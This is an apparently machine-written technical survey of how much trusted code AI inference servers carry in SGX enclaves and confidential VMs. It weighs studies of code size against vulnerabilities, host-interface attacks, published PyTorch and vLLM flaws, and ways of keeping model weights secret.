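The first two layers contain more than 3 million lines, although that total mixes compiled lines with source files. Research on enclaves has mostly counted only these layers. Shanker and colleagues ran CPython in an enclave but did not count programs, because those depend on the developer. Lee and colleagues trusted all of PyTorch without measuring its size. Kuvaiskii and colleagues' kernel figures don't include NVIDIA's driver, which the company distributes separately from Linux. A total for the whole server would therefore be a guess, but it must be well above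 3 million lines.

A useful count would have to list the release of each component, because AI software changes quickly. For open-source layers, it should cover the lines the compiler used, as in Kuvaiskii and colleagues' table. Python code needs a separate entry because the interpreter runs it without compiling it to machine code in advance. For closed layers, the size of the code segment is the best substitute. The count should also separate the files present in the VM from those a running server loads.

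The size of the closed layers can't be reliably converted into lines of code using the ratio for Linux. The Linux kernels in Kuvaiskii and colleagues' table have 8 to 10 bytes of machine code per line, so 100 MB of code would correspond to roughly 10 million lines. GPU libraries, however, often contain many compiled versions of the same function, for different generations of GPU, number formats and matrix sizes. A library may therefore be huge even though its source is much smaller, and only a few versions will run on any one server.

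Some of the trusted code is created after the server starts. PyTorch can generate and compile GPU code for a particular model, and NVIDIA's driver can translate portable GPU code into instructions for the machine's GPU. Attestation can cover these compilers, but a count of installed files doesn't include the code they generate.

Even a model file can contain code. PyTorch's traditional file format relies on pickle, a Python format whose files can run commands when loaded. In Gramine's example, encryption stops the host from replacing the AlexNet file, but the user still has to trust whoever created it. Formats that store only numbers avoid this problem, and PyTorch can restrict what a file can do when loaded.

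Shrinking the library OS removes a smaller share of the trusted code on a GPU server because the server's other software is so large. Replacing glibc with musl would have removed 89% of Graphene-SGX's trusted code in 2017. On a GPU server, the same change would remove about 1.2 million source lines but leave the kernel, PyTorch, the driver and the CUDA libraries unchanged. To make the trusted code much smaller, developers would also have to replace or isolate those layers.

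## Whether more trusted code brings more exploitable flaws

An AI server in a confidential VM contains well over 3 million lines of trusted code, and the builders of enclave systems disagree about how much that matters. Lind and colleagues, who built Glamdring, write that even in well-engineered software the number of bugs is "proportional to the size of the code", and that an attacker has to exploit only one vulnerability in an enclave to defeat its protection. They rely on earlier studies for the link between code size and bugs and don't measure it themselves.

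Tsai and colleagues, who built Graphene-SGX, reply that only order-of-magnitude differences in code size correlate with more reported vulnerabilities. They call the data inconclusive for smaller differences and argue that a more general library OS is not necessarily riskier.

### The 2017 study behind the tenfold threshold

Tsai and colleagues base this on a position paper by Jain, Tsai and Porter (2017), *A Clairvoyant Approach to Evaluating Software (In)Security*. Tsai and Porter co-wrote both papers, so the library-OS builders were citing their own work. The position paper also promotes its own proposal for a machine-learning tool that would predict a program's flaws from many properties of its code. Jain and colleagues found 384 papers at leading conferences that used lines of code to judge security, and only 31 that proved their systems secure.

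They took 164 open-source programs from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue of known security flaws. Each program had at least five years between its oldest and newest entries. Most were written in C. Together they had 5,975 reported vulnerabilities by April 2017. Jain and colleagues counted each program's lines and fitted this trend:

log₁₀(vulnerabilities) = 0.17 + 0.39 × log₁₀(kLoC)

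Reported vulnerabilities increase with code size, but less than proportionally. With an exponent of 0.39, a program with twice as much code has on average about 1.3 times as many reported vulnerabilities, and one with ten times as much has about 2.5 times as many. If the relationship were proportional, the exponent would be 1. The trend explains only 24.66% of the variation between programs, so size is a poor predictor of how many vulnerabilities will be reported in any single program.

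Jain and colleagues conclude that a difference in size is not statistically significant "within one or two orders of magnitude". This range is wider than the one in the Graphene-SGX paper because it could include a hundredfold difference. They give no test for either limit. The fitted line has no step at a tenfold or hundredfold difference, and with 164 programs a trend this strong is very unlikely to be chance. The data therefore supports a weak, noisy relationship at all sizes better than a threshold.

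The choice of programs may also have flattened the trend. A small program with no reported flaws, or only one, could not qualify.

Counts of reported flaws also depend on how hard people look for them. New CVE reports rose from 1,020 in 2000 to 14,714 in 2017, according to the magazine ;login: (2019), but the amount of software in use also grew, and people may have become better at finding and recording flaws. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) compared 2,422 software packages and found slightly more reported vulnerabilities in those with better security practices, though the relationship was very weak (R² = 0.03). Careful developers may report more of the flaws they find.

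### What happened when developers deleted code

Comparing versions of one program avoids some of these problems. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) studied eight cryptographic libraries using the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds details to the CVE list. Four major releases of OpenSSL between 2005 and 2015 each introduced between 0.8 and 1.8 known flaws per thousand lines of added code. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.8 between lines added and flaws introduced, but the numbers in its table give 0.4. Either way, four releases are too few to establish a trend.

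Blessing and colleagues' other test is more informative. After Heartbleed became public in April 2014, the OpenBSD project copied OpenSSL and removed 22% of the code to make LibreSSL, and Google removed 70% to make BoringSSL. Blessing and colleagues looked at 59 flaws that were already in OpenSSL at the time but were discovered only after both copies had been released. Of these, 15 (25%) did not affect LibreSSL and 24 (41%) did not affect BoringSSL.

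This is good evidence that deleting code removes flaws. LibreSSL's flaws fell roughly in proportion to the code removed, as Lind and colleagues would expect. BoringSSL's fell much less than proportionally, by close to the 37% that Jain and colleagues' trend would give. The 30% of the code that BoringSSL kept contained 35 of the 59 flaws, about 3.4 times as many per line as the code it dropped. Google had removed outdated ciphers and other features that its browser and phones didn't need. People probably use and examine the remaining code more, so they find more of its flaws.

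GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) supports the idea that potential vulnerabilities, a looser measure than exploitable flaws, increase in proportion to the amount of code. GitHub ran its code scanner on five years of changes to several thousand popular projects and found that a line written in 2020 was as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016. But the scanner flagged these automatically, and many such warnings turn out to be harmless.

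### Which enclaves differ by more than tenfold

The table applies the tenfold threshold to the size comparisons between enclave systems. The last column uses Jain and colleagues' trend to estimate how many times more reported flaws the larger system would have. This estimate is only a rough guide, since they studied ordinary programs.

| Larger and smaller system | Ratio of lines | More than tenfold? | Ratio of flaws on the trend |
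|---|---|---|---|
| Graphene-SGX and SCONE | 7.2 | No | 2.2 |
| Graphene-SGX and Panoply, as Panoply's developers published it | 127 | Yes | 6.6 |
| The same, with Intel's development kit counted consistently | 9–27 | Probably | 2.4–3.6 |
| The same, with OpenSSL in both enclaves | 4 | No | 1.7 |
| Memcached on Graphene-SGX and split by Glamdring | 17 | Yes | 3.0 |
| Memcached on SCONE and split by Glamdring | 3.5 | No | 1.6 |
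| Ubuntu's kernel and Gramine-TDX | 36 | Yes | 4.0 |
| The same, with glibc in both | 2.5 | No | 1.4 |

Tsai and colleagues apply their threshold only to the library OS and the shims, not the C library, and by that count all the systems fall within one order of magnitude of each other. But an enclave's owner must also trust the C library, and with it included, the difference between Glamdring's version of Memcached and Graphene-SGX exceeds the threshold. Only Panoply's published figure exceeds the stricter hundredfold limit, and that figure is based on different counting methods for the two systems.

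Even a tenfold cut in trusted code may not make an enclave secure, because a single exploitable flaw can expose everything in it. Suppose flaws occur independently and an enclave has 20 exploitable ones on average. The trend implies that a tenfold cut would leave about 8, and the chance of having none would still be below 0.1%. If the enclave started with an average of one, the same cut would raise the chance of having none from 37% to 67%. Reducing trusted code therefore helps most when there is already little of it, which favours the partitioners' small enclaves over a trimmed Linux kernel.

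### What turns a flaw into a leak

An attacker can exploit a flaw only by getting input to it. In the hospital's image service, a memory error in the decoder is dangerous because anyone who uploads an image chooses the bytes the decoder reads. The same error may be harmless in code that the service never calls. Ghosn and Kogias rely on this distinction when they say that size is irrelevant for code that avoids vulnerable interfaces.

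Attacks usually involve only a small part of a program. *X.js* (2026) collects flaws in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, with a demonstration attack for each. In 2026 the median attack ran 63 distinct lines of the package's code, up from 18–21 in 2021 and 2022. Over the same period, the packages with newly reported flaws got larger, and the attacks needed more preparation, such as starting a server or configuring a database. A large package still has more places to look for a flaw, and packages with several reported flaws tended to be larger than the rest.

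An attacker who reaches a flaw must still use it to get access to secrets. Early versions of Graphene-SGX made this easier, because Tsai and colleagues had to leave enclave pages both writable and executable. Linux libraries often keep code on the same memory page as addresses that the loader must fill in, and the first version of SGX could not remove write permission afterwards.

An attacker who could make the image decoder write outside its buffer might add instructions that read the decryption key and copy it to ordinary memory, where the host could read it. With stricter permissions, the attacker would need return-oriented programming, which is harder. A smaller library OS with the same page permissions would have had the same weakness.

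### Flaws in PyTorch and serving engines

AI software has had serious flaws in code that would sit inside the protected boundary. Outside users could reach some of these flaws, while exploiting others required control of a model file.

A 2025 flaw in PyTorch let a model file run commands when loaded, even in a restricted mode that PyTorch's documentation treated as safe. Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces the report by Ji'an Zhou, who demonstrated the flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail*, it affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. Someone who only sends prompts to a server can't use this flaw. It threatens operators who load models from strangers and services that run their customers' own models, and attestation would not reveal it.

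Some clients of vLLM, a widely used engine for serving language models, send it prompt embeddings, which are lists of numbers that take the place of text. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* explains that vLLM did not check these properly, so a malicious client could corrupt its memory, crash it and possibly run code on the server. *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2025) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz as saying that any user with access to the programming interface could exploit the flaw.

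The cause lay partly in PyTorch 2.8.0, which had turned off some integrity checks by default, and vLLM's code had no adequate check of its own. An auditor who read only vLLM could easily have missed the problem. A count of lines of code doesn't measure this kind of risk, which comes from how components depend on one another.

A vLLM flaw from February 2026 closely resembles the hospital's malformed image. When vLLM received an invalid image, its error message disclosed a memory address. Systems normally place data at unpredictable addresses to hinder attackers. According to NVD, the disclosure cut the number of possible guesses from 4 billion to about eight. An attacker could combine the disclosed address with a memory error in the video-decoding software. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reports that a link to a malicious video was then enough to run commands on a server with a video model.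 vLLM requires no login by default, and enabling its access keys didn't prevent the attack. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical. Version 0.14.1 fixed it.

Some failures expose data without giving the attacker control over the server. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM and a rival engine, SGLang, with a tool called GRIEF. It simulates ordinary clients and varies when their requests arrive, overlap and stop. When an output looks wrong, GRIEF repeats the requests under controlled conditions to rule out normal variation in the model's answers.

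GRIEF found 15 potential vulnerabilities, and the developers had confirmed 10 by the time of writing. Seven of the confirmed ones were failures to keep requests apart. In one case, the engine reused stored intermediate results from one request while answering another, and the second answer contained a value from the first. In another, one client's requests made other clients wait more than 1,300 times as long for their answers to start.

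Mixing up requests is a serious failure for a confidential server. Although the host sees only encrypted traffic, the server may encrypt one customer's data and send it to another. Erebor's separate sandboxes would prevent this, but they would also prevent much of the sharing between customers that makes serving engines efficient.

Most reported flaws in AI software are of familiar kinds. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories and found no weakness specific to language models. Code injection was the most common category, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of stored data. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) found that software for training, optimising and serving models averaged 7.3 CVEs per project, more than any other layer it studied.

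The attacks on vLLM used features that it offers to its clients. None needed a flaw in the Linux kernel or glibc, which contribute millions of lines to a server's trusted code. An operator who doesn't need video or prompt embeddings would probably gain more by removing those features than by replacing glibc with musl.

### AI systems that search for flaws

The effort of reading a large codebase used to give it some protection. In the three cryptographic libraries with good enough records, Blessing and colleagues found that the median flaw was exploitable for 4.18 years before a fix came out. AI systems that can read and test code reduce the work of searching every layer of a server, including old libraries that few people look at. An attacker with such a system has more to gain from a large trusted computing base than from a small one.

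Defenders can run the same search before they release the code. Automated testing already finds flaws. GRIEF, which varies requests and doesn't read source code, found its flaws in eight-hour campaigns on each engine. Language models can also help with repairs, and in 2026 TEERepair used them on known mistakes at hand-split boundaries. But results on older test sets may overstate how well tools find flaws. *X.js* shows that recent flaws occur in larger packages and take more setup to trigger, so success on older, simpler cases is limited evidence that a tool will find them.

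After Heartbleed, many more people searched OpenSSL's code for flaws, and they found the 59 older ones by the end of 2016. Blessing and colleagues, whose records run to 2020, saw no further reports of flaws from before April 2014. Either the search had removed most of the old flaws, or people had moved on to newer code. If the search was responsible, then repeated searches that take little effort should eventually help defenders more than attackers when code seldom changes.

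AI serving software changes constantly, however, and each release can bring new flaws. An attacker needs only one serious flaw that the defenders haven't fixed. Enclaves delay fixes, because clients have to accept a new measurement after each one. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the two versions to find the flaw and then attack servers that still run the old version. As finding flaws takes less effort, the case for a small trusted computing base therefore seems likely to get stronger, at least for software that changes as fast as vLLM.

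### Whether AI makes verified code practical

Unlike a search, which can only find some flaws, a proof can rule out a whole class of them. But Jain and colleagues wrote in 2017 that few people had the expertise to use the proof tools, and that it was hard to write a specification, the precise statement of what the code must do, that excluded every attack.

AI systems that write machine-checked proofs help with the shortage of expertise. Nobody has to trust the AI system, because a separate program checks each step of the proof. These systems make it more realistic to verify small, stable components, such as a shim or the mediator in Ghosn and Kogias's design, and to repair the proof after each update. The owner still has to trust the proof checker, the compiler, the hardware and the specification.

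Some flaws violate a simple specification, such as that a decoder should never read or write outside its own buffers. Proving that a decoder meets this specification would have ruled out the memory error in the video attack on vLLM. Memory errors accounted for about 37% of the classified flaws in the cryptographic libraries that Blessing and colleagues studied, so proving this property alone would be valuable.

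Ruling out other flaws requires much more demanding specifications. Zhao and colleagues say that a request's output should depend only on its own prompt and on any sharing that the operator has configured. To prove this for a serving engine, someone would have to describe how it schedules requests, stores intermediate results and uses the GPU, whose libraries are mostly closed-source. An AI system could draft the description, but if the draft overlooked one form of sharing, the proof could succeed even though the leak remained.

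AI-written proofs therefore weaken Ghosn and Kogias's objection to relying on verification, but mainly for software that is small, open and easy to specify. A GPU server has few such components.

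## Whether a larger enclave has a safer boundary with the host

The attacks on vLLM came from ordinary users. An enclave must also withstand attacks from its host, which answers its requests and decides when its threads run. Supporters of library OSes argue that the extra trusted code helps protect against the host, because a program that includes its own operating-system functions needs less from it.

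Suppose the hospital's program opens a patient's scan. If the enclave contains only a shim, the shim sends the file's name to the host and gets back a size, a date and the contents. This reveals the name to the host, and the shim may be unable to check the date. If the enclave contains a whole file system, as Haven's does, it can request a numbered block from an encrypted disk. The request reveals little about the patient, and the block is easy to check. Tsai and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more code inside the enclave enlarges the TCB but can make the interface smaller and simpler, which lowers the risk of an Iago attack.

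### How many calls cross the boundary

Priebe, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2019) took this idea furthest in *SGX-LKL*. They first decided what the host should do, then put everything else in the enclave, using a version of the Linux kernel rebuilt as a library. Their system needs only seven calls. Two read and write disk blocks, two receive and send network packets, one waits for network activity, one passes signals into the enclave to report events such as memory faults, and one reads the time.

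They also counted the calls in three other systems and classified the data that each call carries:

| System | Calls | File and network parameters that reveal a name to the host | File and network replies that trusted code has to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoply | 302 | 49 | 74 |
| Graphene-SGX | 38 | 6 | 7 |
| Haven | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| SGX-LKL | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The systems' own developers counted slightly fewer calls, 22 for Haven and 28 for Graphene-SGX. For comparison, Linux has roughly 360 system calls and the C library roughly 2,000 functions. Panoply's count would be higher if its prototype supported more of the C library. Priebe and colleagues couldn't inspect SCONE's code but expected its interface to resemble Panoply's.

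Programs split by Glamdring have wide interfaces too, according to Lind and colleagues:

| Program | Ecalls | Ocalls | Crossings per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memcached | 41 | 146 | 1 ecall and 2 ocalls to read or write a value |
| LibreSSL | 171 | 613 | 6,617 ecalls and 110 ocalls to sign a certificate |
| Digital Bitbox | 114 | 51 | 4 ecalls and no ocalls to sign a transaction |

LibreSSL's interface is so wide because the split divides a tightly connected library. About half of its ocalls only give the enclave access to variables stored outside it.

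But partitioning doesn't always widen the boundary. Code outside the enclave can make its own system calls, so the enclave may not need files or a network. VC3's enclaves, for example, make only two calls to the outside. The tradeoff that Tsai and colleagues describe applies mainly to existing programs, which were not written for such a narrow interface.

### Why the number of calls misleads

The boundary's safety depends more on the kind of data that crosses it than on the number of calls. Priebe and colleagues consider blocks of data the easiest to protect, because trusted code can encrypt them, pad them to a fixed size and check them for changes. Values such as a file's size are the hardest, because a false one may look plausible. A system with ten calls that return such values could be harder to defend than one with fifty that only move encrypted blocks.

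The host can also learn from the timing and pattern of calls, even when it can't read their contents. SGX-LKL hides this pattern by adding dummy calls, shuffling disk blocks and sending network traffic at a constant rate. On SGX hardware, a set of benchmark programs ran 3.1 times slower than normal with this protection and 1.5 times slower without it.

Another problem is that each split program has a unique interface. Lind and colleagues argue that the host can't gain anything by making Glamdring's ecalls in an unexpected order, because the analysis has put all the code that affects the secrets inside the enclave. However, 82 of Memcached's 146 ocalls go to C library functions that Intel's development kit doesn't provide inside the enclave. Glamdring checks the replies only against what its analysis can infer about them, and Lind and colleagues suggest adding checks like SCONE's.

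### The 28 calls of Graphene-SGX

Tsai and colleagues sorted Graphene-SGX's calls by what a hostile host could do with each one:

| Class | Calls | What the host can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 18 | Nothing that trusted code can't easily detect | Placing part of a file in ordinary memory, where trusted code copies it and checks its hash |
| Benign | 6 | Break the rules, but trusted code can reject the reply or compensate | Sending waiting data to a disk or network, where later integrity checks reveal whether the host did it |
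| Denial of service | 2 | Stall the program | Waiting for another thread, since the host may never wake the waiting thread |
| Unsafe | 2 | Give false answers that trusted code doesn't detect | Reading a file's size and other details |

The other unsafe call lists the files in a directory. If the hospital's program looked there for a patient's opt-out form, the host could leave the form off the list and the program might process the scan anyway. Tsai and colleagues left protecting this information for later work.

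The host can also wake a waiting thread too early. Trusted code therefore has to check whether the thread may continue, because otherwise two threads might change the same data at once. SGX-LKL avoids this call to the host by scheduling its threads inside the enclave.

This classification covers what correctly written trusted code could check, but outside reviewers found in 2019 that Graphene-SGX did not perform every check properly.

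### Host inputs in confidential VMs

A guest kernel doesn't have a clear list of calls to the host, so Kuvaiskii and colleagues counted the places in each kernel's code that load untrusted data from the host. They used smatch, a tool that analyses source code without running it.

| Kernel | Optional features switched on | Places that load host data |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04 | 2,877 | 15,628 |
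| Linux configured for Intel TDX | 2,836 | 1,098 |
| Linux configured for Firecracker | 789 | 911 |
| Gramine-TDX | – | 177 |

The numbers are estimates. The tool misses some inputs and includes others that a human reviewer might consider harmless.

Linux for TDX has 93% fewer host inputs than Ubuntu's kernel, although the two have almost the same number of lines of code. Developers can therefore greatly narrow a kernel's boundary with the host without shrinking the kernel. This supports Ghosn and Kogias's argument that developers should control interfaces instead of counting code.

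Gramine-TDX has both the least code and the fewest inputs from the host, so it doesn't trade one for the other. It interacts with the host through five queues for virtual devices, three memory regions for controlling them and one hardware interrupt. An ordinary kernel contains many drivers and old features that add both code and host inputs. But Gramine-TDX leaves the file system to the host, so it requests files by name, which reveals more than requesting numbered blocks.

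### Flaws in eight enclave runtimes

In *A Tale of Two Worlds*, Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues (2019) reviewed the boundary code of eight runtimes by hand. A runtime is the trusted support code between the host and the program. Two of the eight were library OSes, Graphene-SGX and SGX-LKL. Three were development kits from Intel, Microsoft and Google for writing or splitting enclave programs. The other three were Fortanix's system for Rust programs and two research systems for other processors.

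All eight runtimes had flaws, 35 in total. Some were in the code that runs first when the host enters the enclave. The host still controls most of the processor's registers at that point, and the runtime has to reset any that could mislead the program. Intel's and Microsoft's kits didn't reset a flag that sets the direction in which the processor copies data, so the host could make the enclave overwrite its own memory. Graphene-SGX did reset this flag, but a false value from the host could make it or SGX-LKL continue with the wrong stack, the memory that records where each function should return. The three kits handled this correctly.

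Other flaws involved the data that crosses the boundary. Intel's kit automatically generates code to check this data, but the code measured the length of text before checking that the text was outside the enclave. The host could learn about protected memory by observing the measurement, and Van Bulck and colleagues used this leak to recover an encryption key. Intel fixed the problem by letting the untrusted side supply the length and adding an end marker to the text inside the enclave. Microsoft then made a similar change but left out the end marker, which introduced a memory error that let a program read or write past the end of the text.

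Graphene-SGX's flaws show the limits of its developers' classification. The developers had rated all seven network calls safe or benign, but in the call that accepts a connection, Graphene-SGX checked an address while it was still in memory that the host could change, and then read it again. Ma and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in hand-split TrustZone projects. Graphene-SGX's developers had rated the call for listing a directory unsafe because the host could give false information about files, but the call had a worse problem, since a false length from the host could make the enclave write past the end of a buffer.

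Van Bulck and colleagues compare the two approaches directly on two kinds of flaw:

- **False replies to ocalls.** The kits have few built-in ocalls, so they have fewer replies to check. Library OSes have to check replies to complicated system calls, and both had several flaws of this kind. Microsoft's kit had one, in its attestation code, and Google's had similar problems.
- **Leaks through padding.** Compilers add unused bytes between the fields of a data structure, and these may contain old secrets. A library OS has a fixed set of structures that its developers can check once. Graphene-SGX had no such leaks, though SGX-LKL had at least two. With a kit, each program defines its own structures, so the kit's developers can't check them all in advance.

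SGX-LKL's flaws don't refute the idea of a seven-call interface. Two of them involved replies to ordinary system calls that aren't among the seven, so the reviewers probably examined an earlier version. SGX-LKL also left secret data in the processor's registers when it exited the enclave, a mistake that could happen with any number of calls.

Writing the runtime in a safer language didn't remove the problem either. Fortanix used Rust's type system to control access to untrusted memory, but the code that checked addresses contained an arithmetic error. *Ramming Enclave Gates*, a later talk by Van Bulck and Alder, describes more than 40 flaws from over two years of this research.

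### Testing whole-program systems from both sides

The 2019 review depended on people reading code. In 2025, Liu and colleagues automated the search with a tool named TBouncer. One half runs inside the protected environment and makes system calls with varied arguments. The other half runs on the host, records the requests that arrive and sends back altered replies. TBouncer then compares the two records to find what information leaves the protected environment and which values lack checks.

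Liu and colleagues tested the library OSes Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos on SGX, and Confidential Containers on AMD SEV-SNP. They found 12 new bugs, two of which had received CVE numbers. Their list of problems also includes some that were already known:

| System | Problems |
|---|---|
| Gramine | The host can see which parts of a file the program reads and can bring back old versions of encrypted files. Locks shared between processes are in unprotected memory. |
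| Occlum | Some memory and file calls return wrong results. The host can bring back old files. Programs can get stuck or use up resources while waiting for events. |
| Mystikos | Programs crash when they exceed a memory limit. Files shared with the host have no encryption. |
| Confidential Containers | The VM accepts file systems from the host without checking them. A network driver trusts a length that the host supplies. |

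Several of the Occlum bugs can occur without a hostile host. In one, a call to make read-only memory writable reported success when it should have failed. The error is in a rebuilt operating-system function, and a program that used the host's version would not have had it. Such bugs are a drawback of putting more code in the enclave.

Occlum also provides some of the best evidence for the benefit of a larger enclave. It keeps its file system and a cache inside the enclave, which hides the program's file operations from the host. With Gramine, the host can see which file a program opens and where in the file it reads, even if the contents are encrypted.

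Neither design stopped the host from restoring old versions of files. When Gramine's cache for an encrypted file fills up, it writes an unfinished version to disk, and the host can keep a copy. Liu and colleagues give the example of a database's settings file whose unfinished version lacks the line that requires a password. Encryption doesn't stop the host from restoring that version, because Gramine itself wrote it. Intel's patch allows a larger cache, which makes unfinished versions less common but doesn't guarantee that the program gets the latest version of the file.

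The commands used to manage Confidential Containers form another boundary with the host, which a count of system calls would not include. Operators issue these commands through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In the setup that Liu and colleagues describe, the untrusted host could use Kubernetes commands to run programs inside a protected container or read its logs. The project's developers have proposed a policy, covered by attestation, that lists the commands the owner allows. The owner would have to revise the policy when the container's software changes.

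### False interrupts and signals

The host can also interrupt a protected program without waiting for a request. *WeSee* (2024) calls attacks in which the host sends false notifications to mislead the program Ahoi attacks. They exploit handlers, the code that responds to events, because even a correct handler can do harm if the event never happened.

*Heckler* (2024) demonstrated this against confidential VMs on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. False interrupts bypassed the login checks of OpenSSH and sudo and gave the hypervisor full control of the VM. On SEV-SNP, they also changed the results of statistical programs. One cause was an old Linux feature that lets programs make system calls through an interrupt. The kernel treated an interrupt from the hypervisor as if the program had sent it. A kernel patch fixed this.

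Gramine-TDX ignores the interrupt that Heckler uses, so the attack doesn't work on it. Kuvaiskii and colleagues point out that Heckler used only one of hundreds of potentially vulnerable inputs in Linux, and they expect more attacks like it. They have an interest in promoting their own small kernel, but the example supports their argument, since most cloud programs don't need the old feature that Heckler exploited.

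*WeSee* is harder to attribute to old code because it used a newer kind of exception that is part of SEV-SNP. A smaller kernel would still have to handle these exceptions safely. The attack let the hypervisor read and change the VM's memory, and it exposed the encryption keys of an NGINX web server.

SGX enclaves have a similar weakness even though they contain no kernel. *SIGY* (2024) showed that a hostile operating system can fake signals and make an enclave run its handlers at the wrong time. Both ordinary enclave runtimes and library OSes support signals because many programs need them. Signal delivery may count as a single call, as it does among SGX-LKL's seven, but it can start any handler the program has registered.

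### Which approach has the better record

Neither approach has a clearly better record. Library OSes have a more thoroughly tested boundary, but the tests keep finding flaws in it. Hand-split programs did badly in the studies by Ma and colleagues and by Niu and colleagues. Programs split by tools such as Glamdring have almost no record, because few people have used or attacked them.

The studies are also hard to compare. TBouncer tested no split programs. Van Bulck and colleagues examined the development kits but not the ecalls that developers add to them, and they assumed that the programs themselves had no memory errors, so their results leave out many places where a split program could go wrong. They also had to exclude systems without public source code. Popular open projects attract more reviewers, so a long list of known flaws may partly reflect closer scrutiny.

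The totals also mix flaws of very different severity. A leaked encryption key counts the same as a crash, even though a host can already stop an enclave at any time. Many of the flaws have since been fixed. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would run the same program, such as Memcached, both split and whole, and attack both versions with the same tools.

The one practical advantage of a library OS is that all its users share the same boundary, so a fix for one hospital also protects the others. A hospital that splits its own program has to find and fix the mistakes in its own ecalls. This is a good reason to prefer a maintained library OS to a hand-made split with dozens of calls, but a much weaker reason to prefer one to a small program that can work with only two calls, like those in VC3.

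## Whether AI inference can run from a small trusted part

An AI inference server could in principle make almost as few calls across the enclave boundary as VC3. It needs calls to receive a request and return an answer, but the arithmetic in between needs no files or network. Suppose the hospital has trained its own model to read scans and runs it on a rented server. It now wants to keep the model's weights secret as well as the scans, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

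### Marking the weights as secret

Glamdring's rule puts every function that handles a secret, or anything computed from it, inside the enclave. If the hospital marks the weights as secret, the enclave has to hold the code that decrypts and loads the model, the code that multiplies data by the weights, and the stored intermediate results. The web front end, the request queue and the code that checks customers' accounts never handle the weights and can stay outside. Most logging, such as the time and length of each request, can also stay outside. A debugging log that prints intermediate values has to stay inside, because those values can reveal the weights.

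The rule, applied strictly, would also keep the answers inside, since the model computes them from the weights. The owner therefore has to declare that answers may leave, as Nuzzo and colleagues allow a program to release chosen data. No partition can then stop a customer from training an imitation of the model on those answers.

This split would have limited the 2026 attack on vLLM. If the video decoder runs outside the enclave, an attacker who takes it over can read customers' videos but not the weights. If the videos are secret too, the decoder has to run inside the enclave, preferably in its own compartment.

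*SeSeMI* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a server along these lines for SGX. The web server runs outside the enclaves. The owner encrypts the model, the customer encrypts each request, and a separate enclave holds both keys. This enclave releases the keys to the inference enclave only after attestation, and only if the owner and the customer have both authorised the inference enclave's code. The inference enclave then decrypts the model and the request, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

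SeSeMI's inference enclave has three ecalls and two ocalls, besides those in Intel's development kit and the attestation library. Hu and colleagues added only 780 lines of code to it, and 860 to the enclave that holds the keys. But these counts exclude the inference framework, which does all the arithmetic. Hu and colleagues assume that the code in the enclave has no vulnerabilities and suggest that static analysis could ensure this, which is more plausible for the 780 lines than for the framework.

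### Why weights are harder to isolate than a signing key

A signing key takes up a few hundred bytes, and very little of LibreSSL's code handles it directly. The weights of a language model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter. The inference engine normally reads nearly all the weights to produce each token (a word or part of one).

The code that reads the weights can still be short, because a language model repeats the same few operations in every layer. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these operations into three groups. Linear operations multiply the data by the weights. Attention multiplies data from different tokens together, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. The remaining operations, such as normalisation, need little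 computation.

A model's linear operations contain its proprietary weights and account for much of its arithmetic, so they most need both protection and a GPU, which an SGX enclave can't include. The owner can either run the whole model in the enclave on a smaller engine or keep only part of the model inside and send the rest to an untrusted GPU.

### Smaller engines

TensorFlow Lite is a reduced version of Google's TensorFlow framework for phones and other small devices. Quoc, Gregor and colleagues (2021), in *SECURETF*, ran both versions in SGX enclaves, using SCONE to supply the missing operating-system services. They gave each the same image and the same 91 MB model:

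| | TensorFlow Lite | Full TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the program | 1.9 MB | 87.4 MB |
| Time to classify one image | 0.7 seconds | 49.8 seconds |
| Can train models | No | Yes |

The machines had only the small enclave memory of early SGX, and full TensorFlow nearly filled it before loading the model. Much of the 71-fold difference in speed would probably disappear on a current server, but TensorFlow Lite would still be 46 times smaller than full TensorFlow.

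The choice of support system mattered much less. With a 163 MB model, TensorFlow Lite took 1.4 times as long on the library OS Graphene-SGX as on secureTF, but with a 42 MB model it took only 3% longer.

In an earlier version of the system, the engine needed little of the enclave's memory. *TENSORSCONE* (Kunkel, Quoc and colleagues, 2019) reports a 1.2 MB program and a 15 MB library, compared with a 163 MB model. The whole process used about 330 MB, far more than the enclave memory available. It classified 0.85 images a second, compared with 2.7 outside an enclave.

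TensorFlow Lite, the smaller engine, supports fewer operations than full TensorFlow, and developers have to train a model elsewhere and convert it to a special format. TensorSCONE worked only with C++ programs, because SCONE did not yet support a system call that TensorFlow's Python package needed. secureTF later added Python, but using it brings the Python interpreter back into the enclave. Neither system protected work on a GPU. secureTF could train models with full TensorFlow, but about 14 times more slowly than on an unprotected machine.

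Quoc and colleagues, some of whom work for the company behind SCONE, report that four customers use secureTF in production. One of them turns handwritten documents into text and wants to protect both its customers' documents and its own model. This approach clearly works for a small image model, but the trusted code is still larger than the engine because it includes SCONE and its C library.

SeSeMI tested two other engines, but only on image models. TensorFlow Lite Micro is made for even smaller devices. Apache TVM is a compiler that turns a trained model into code for the operations that model uses. Compiling a model ahead of time can remove the need for a general interpreter in the enclave, but the owner then has to trust the compiler.

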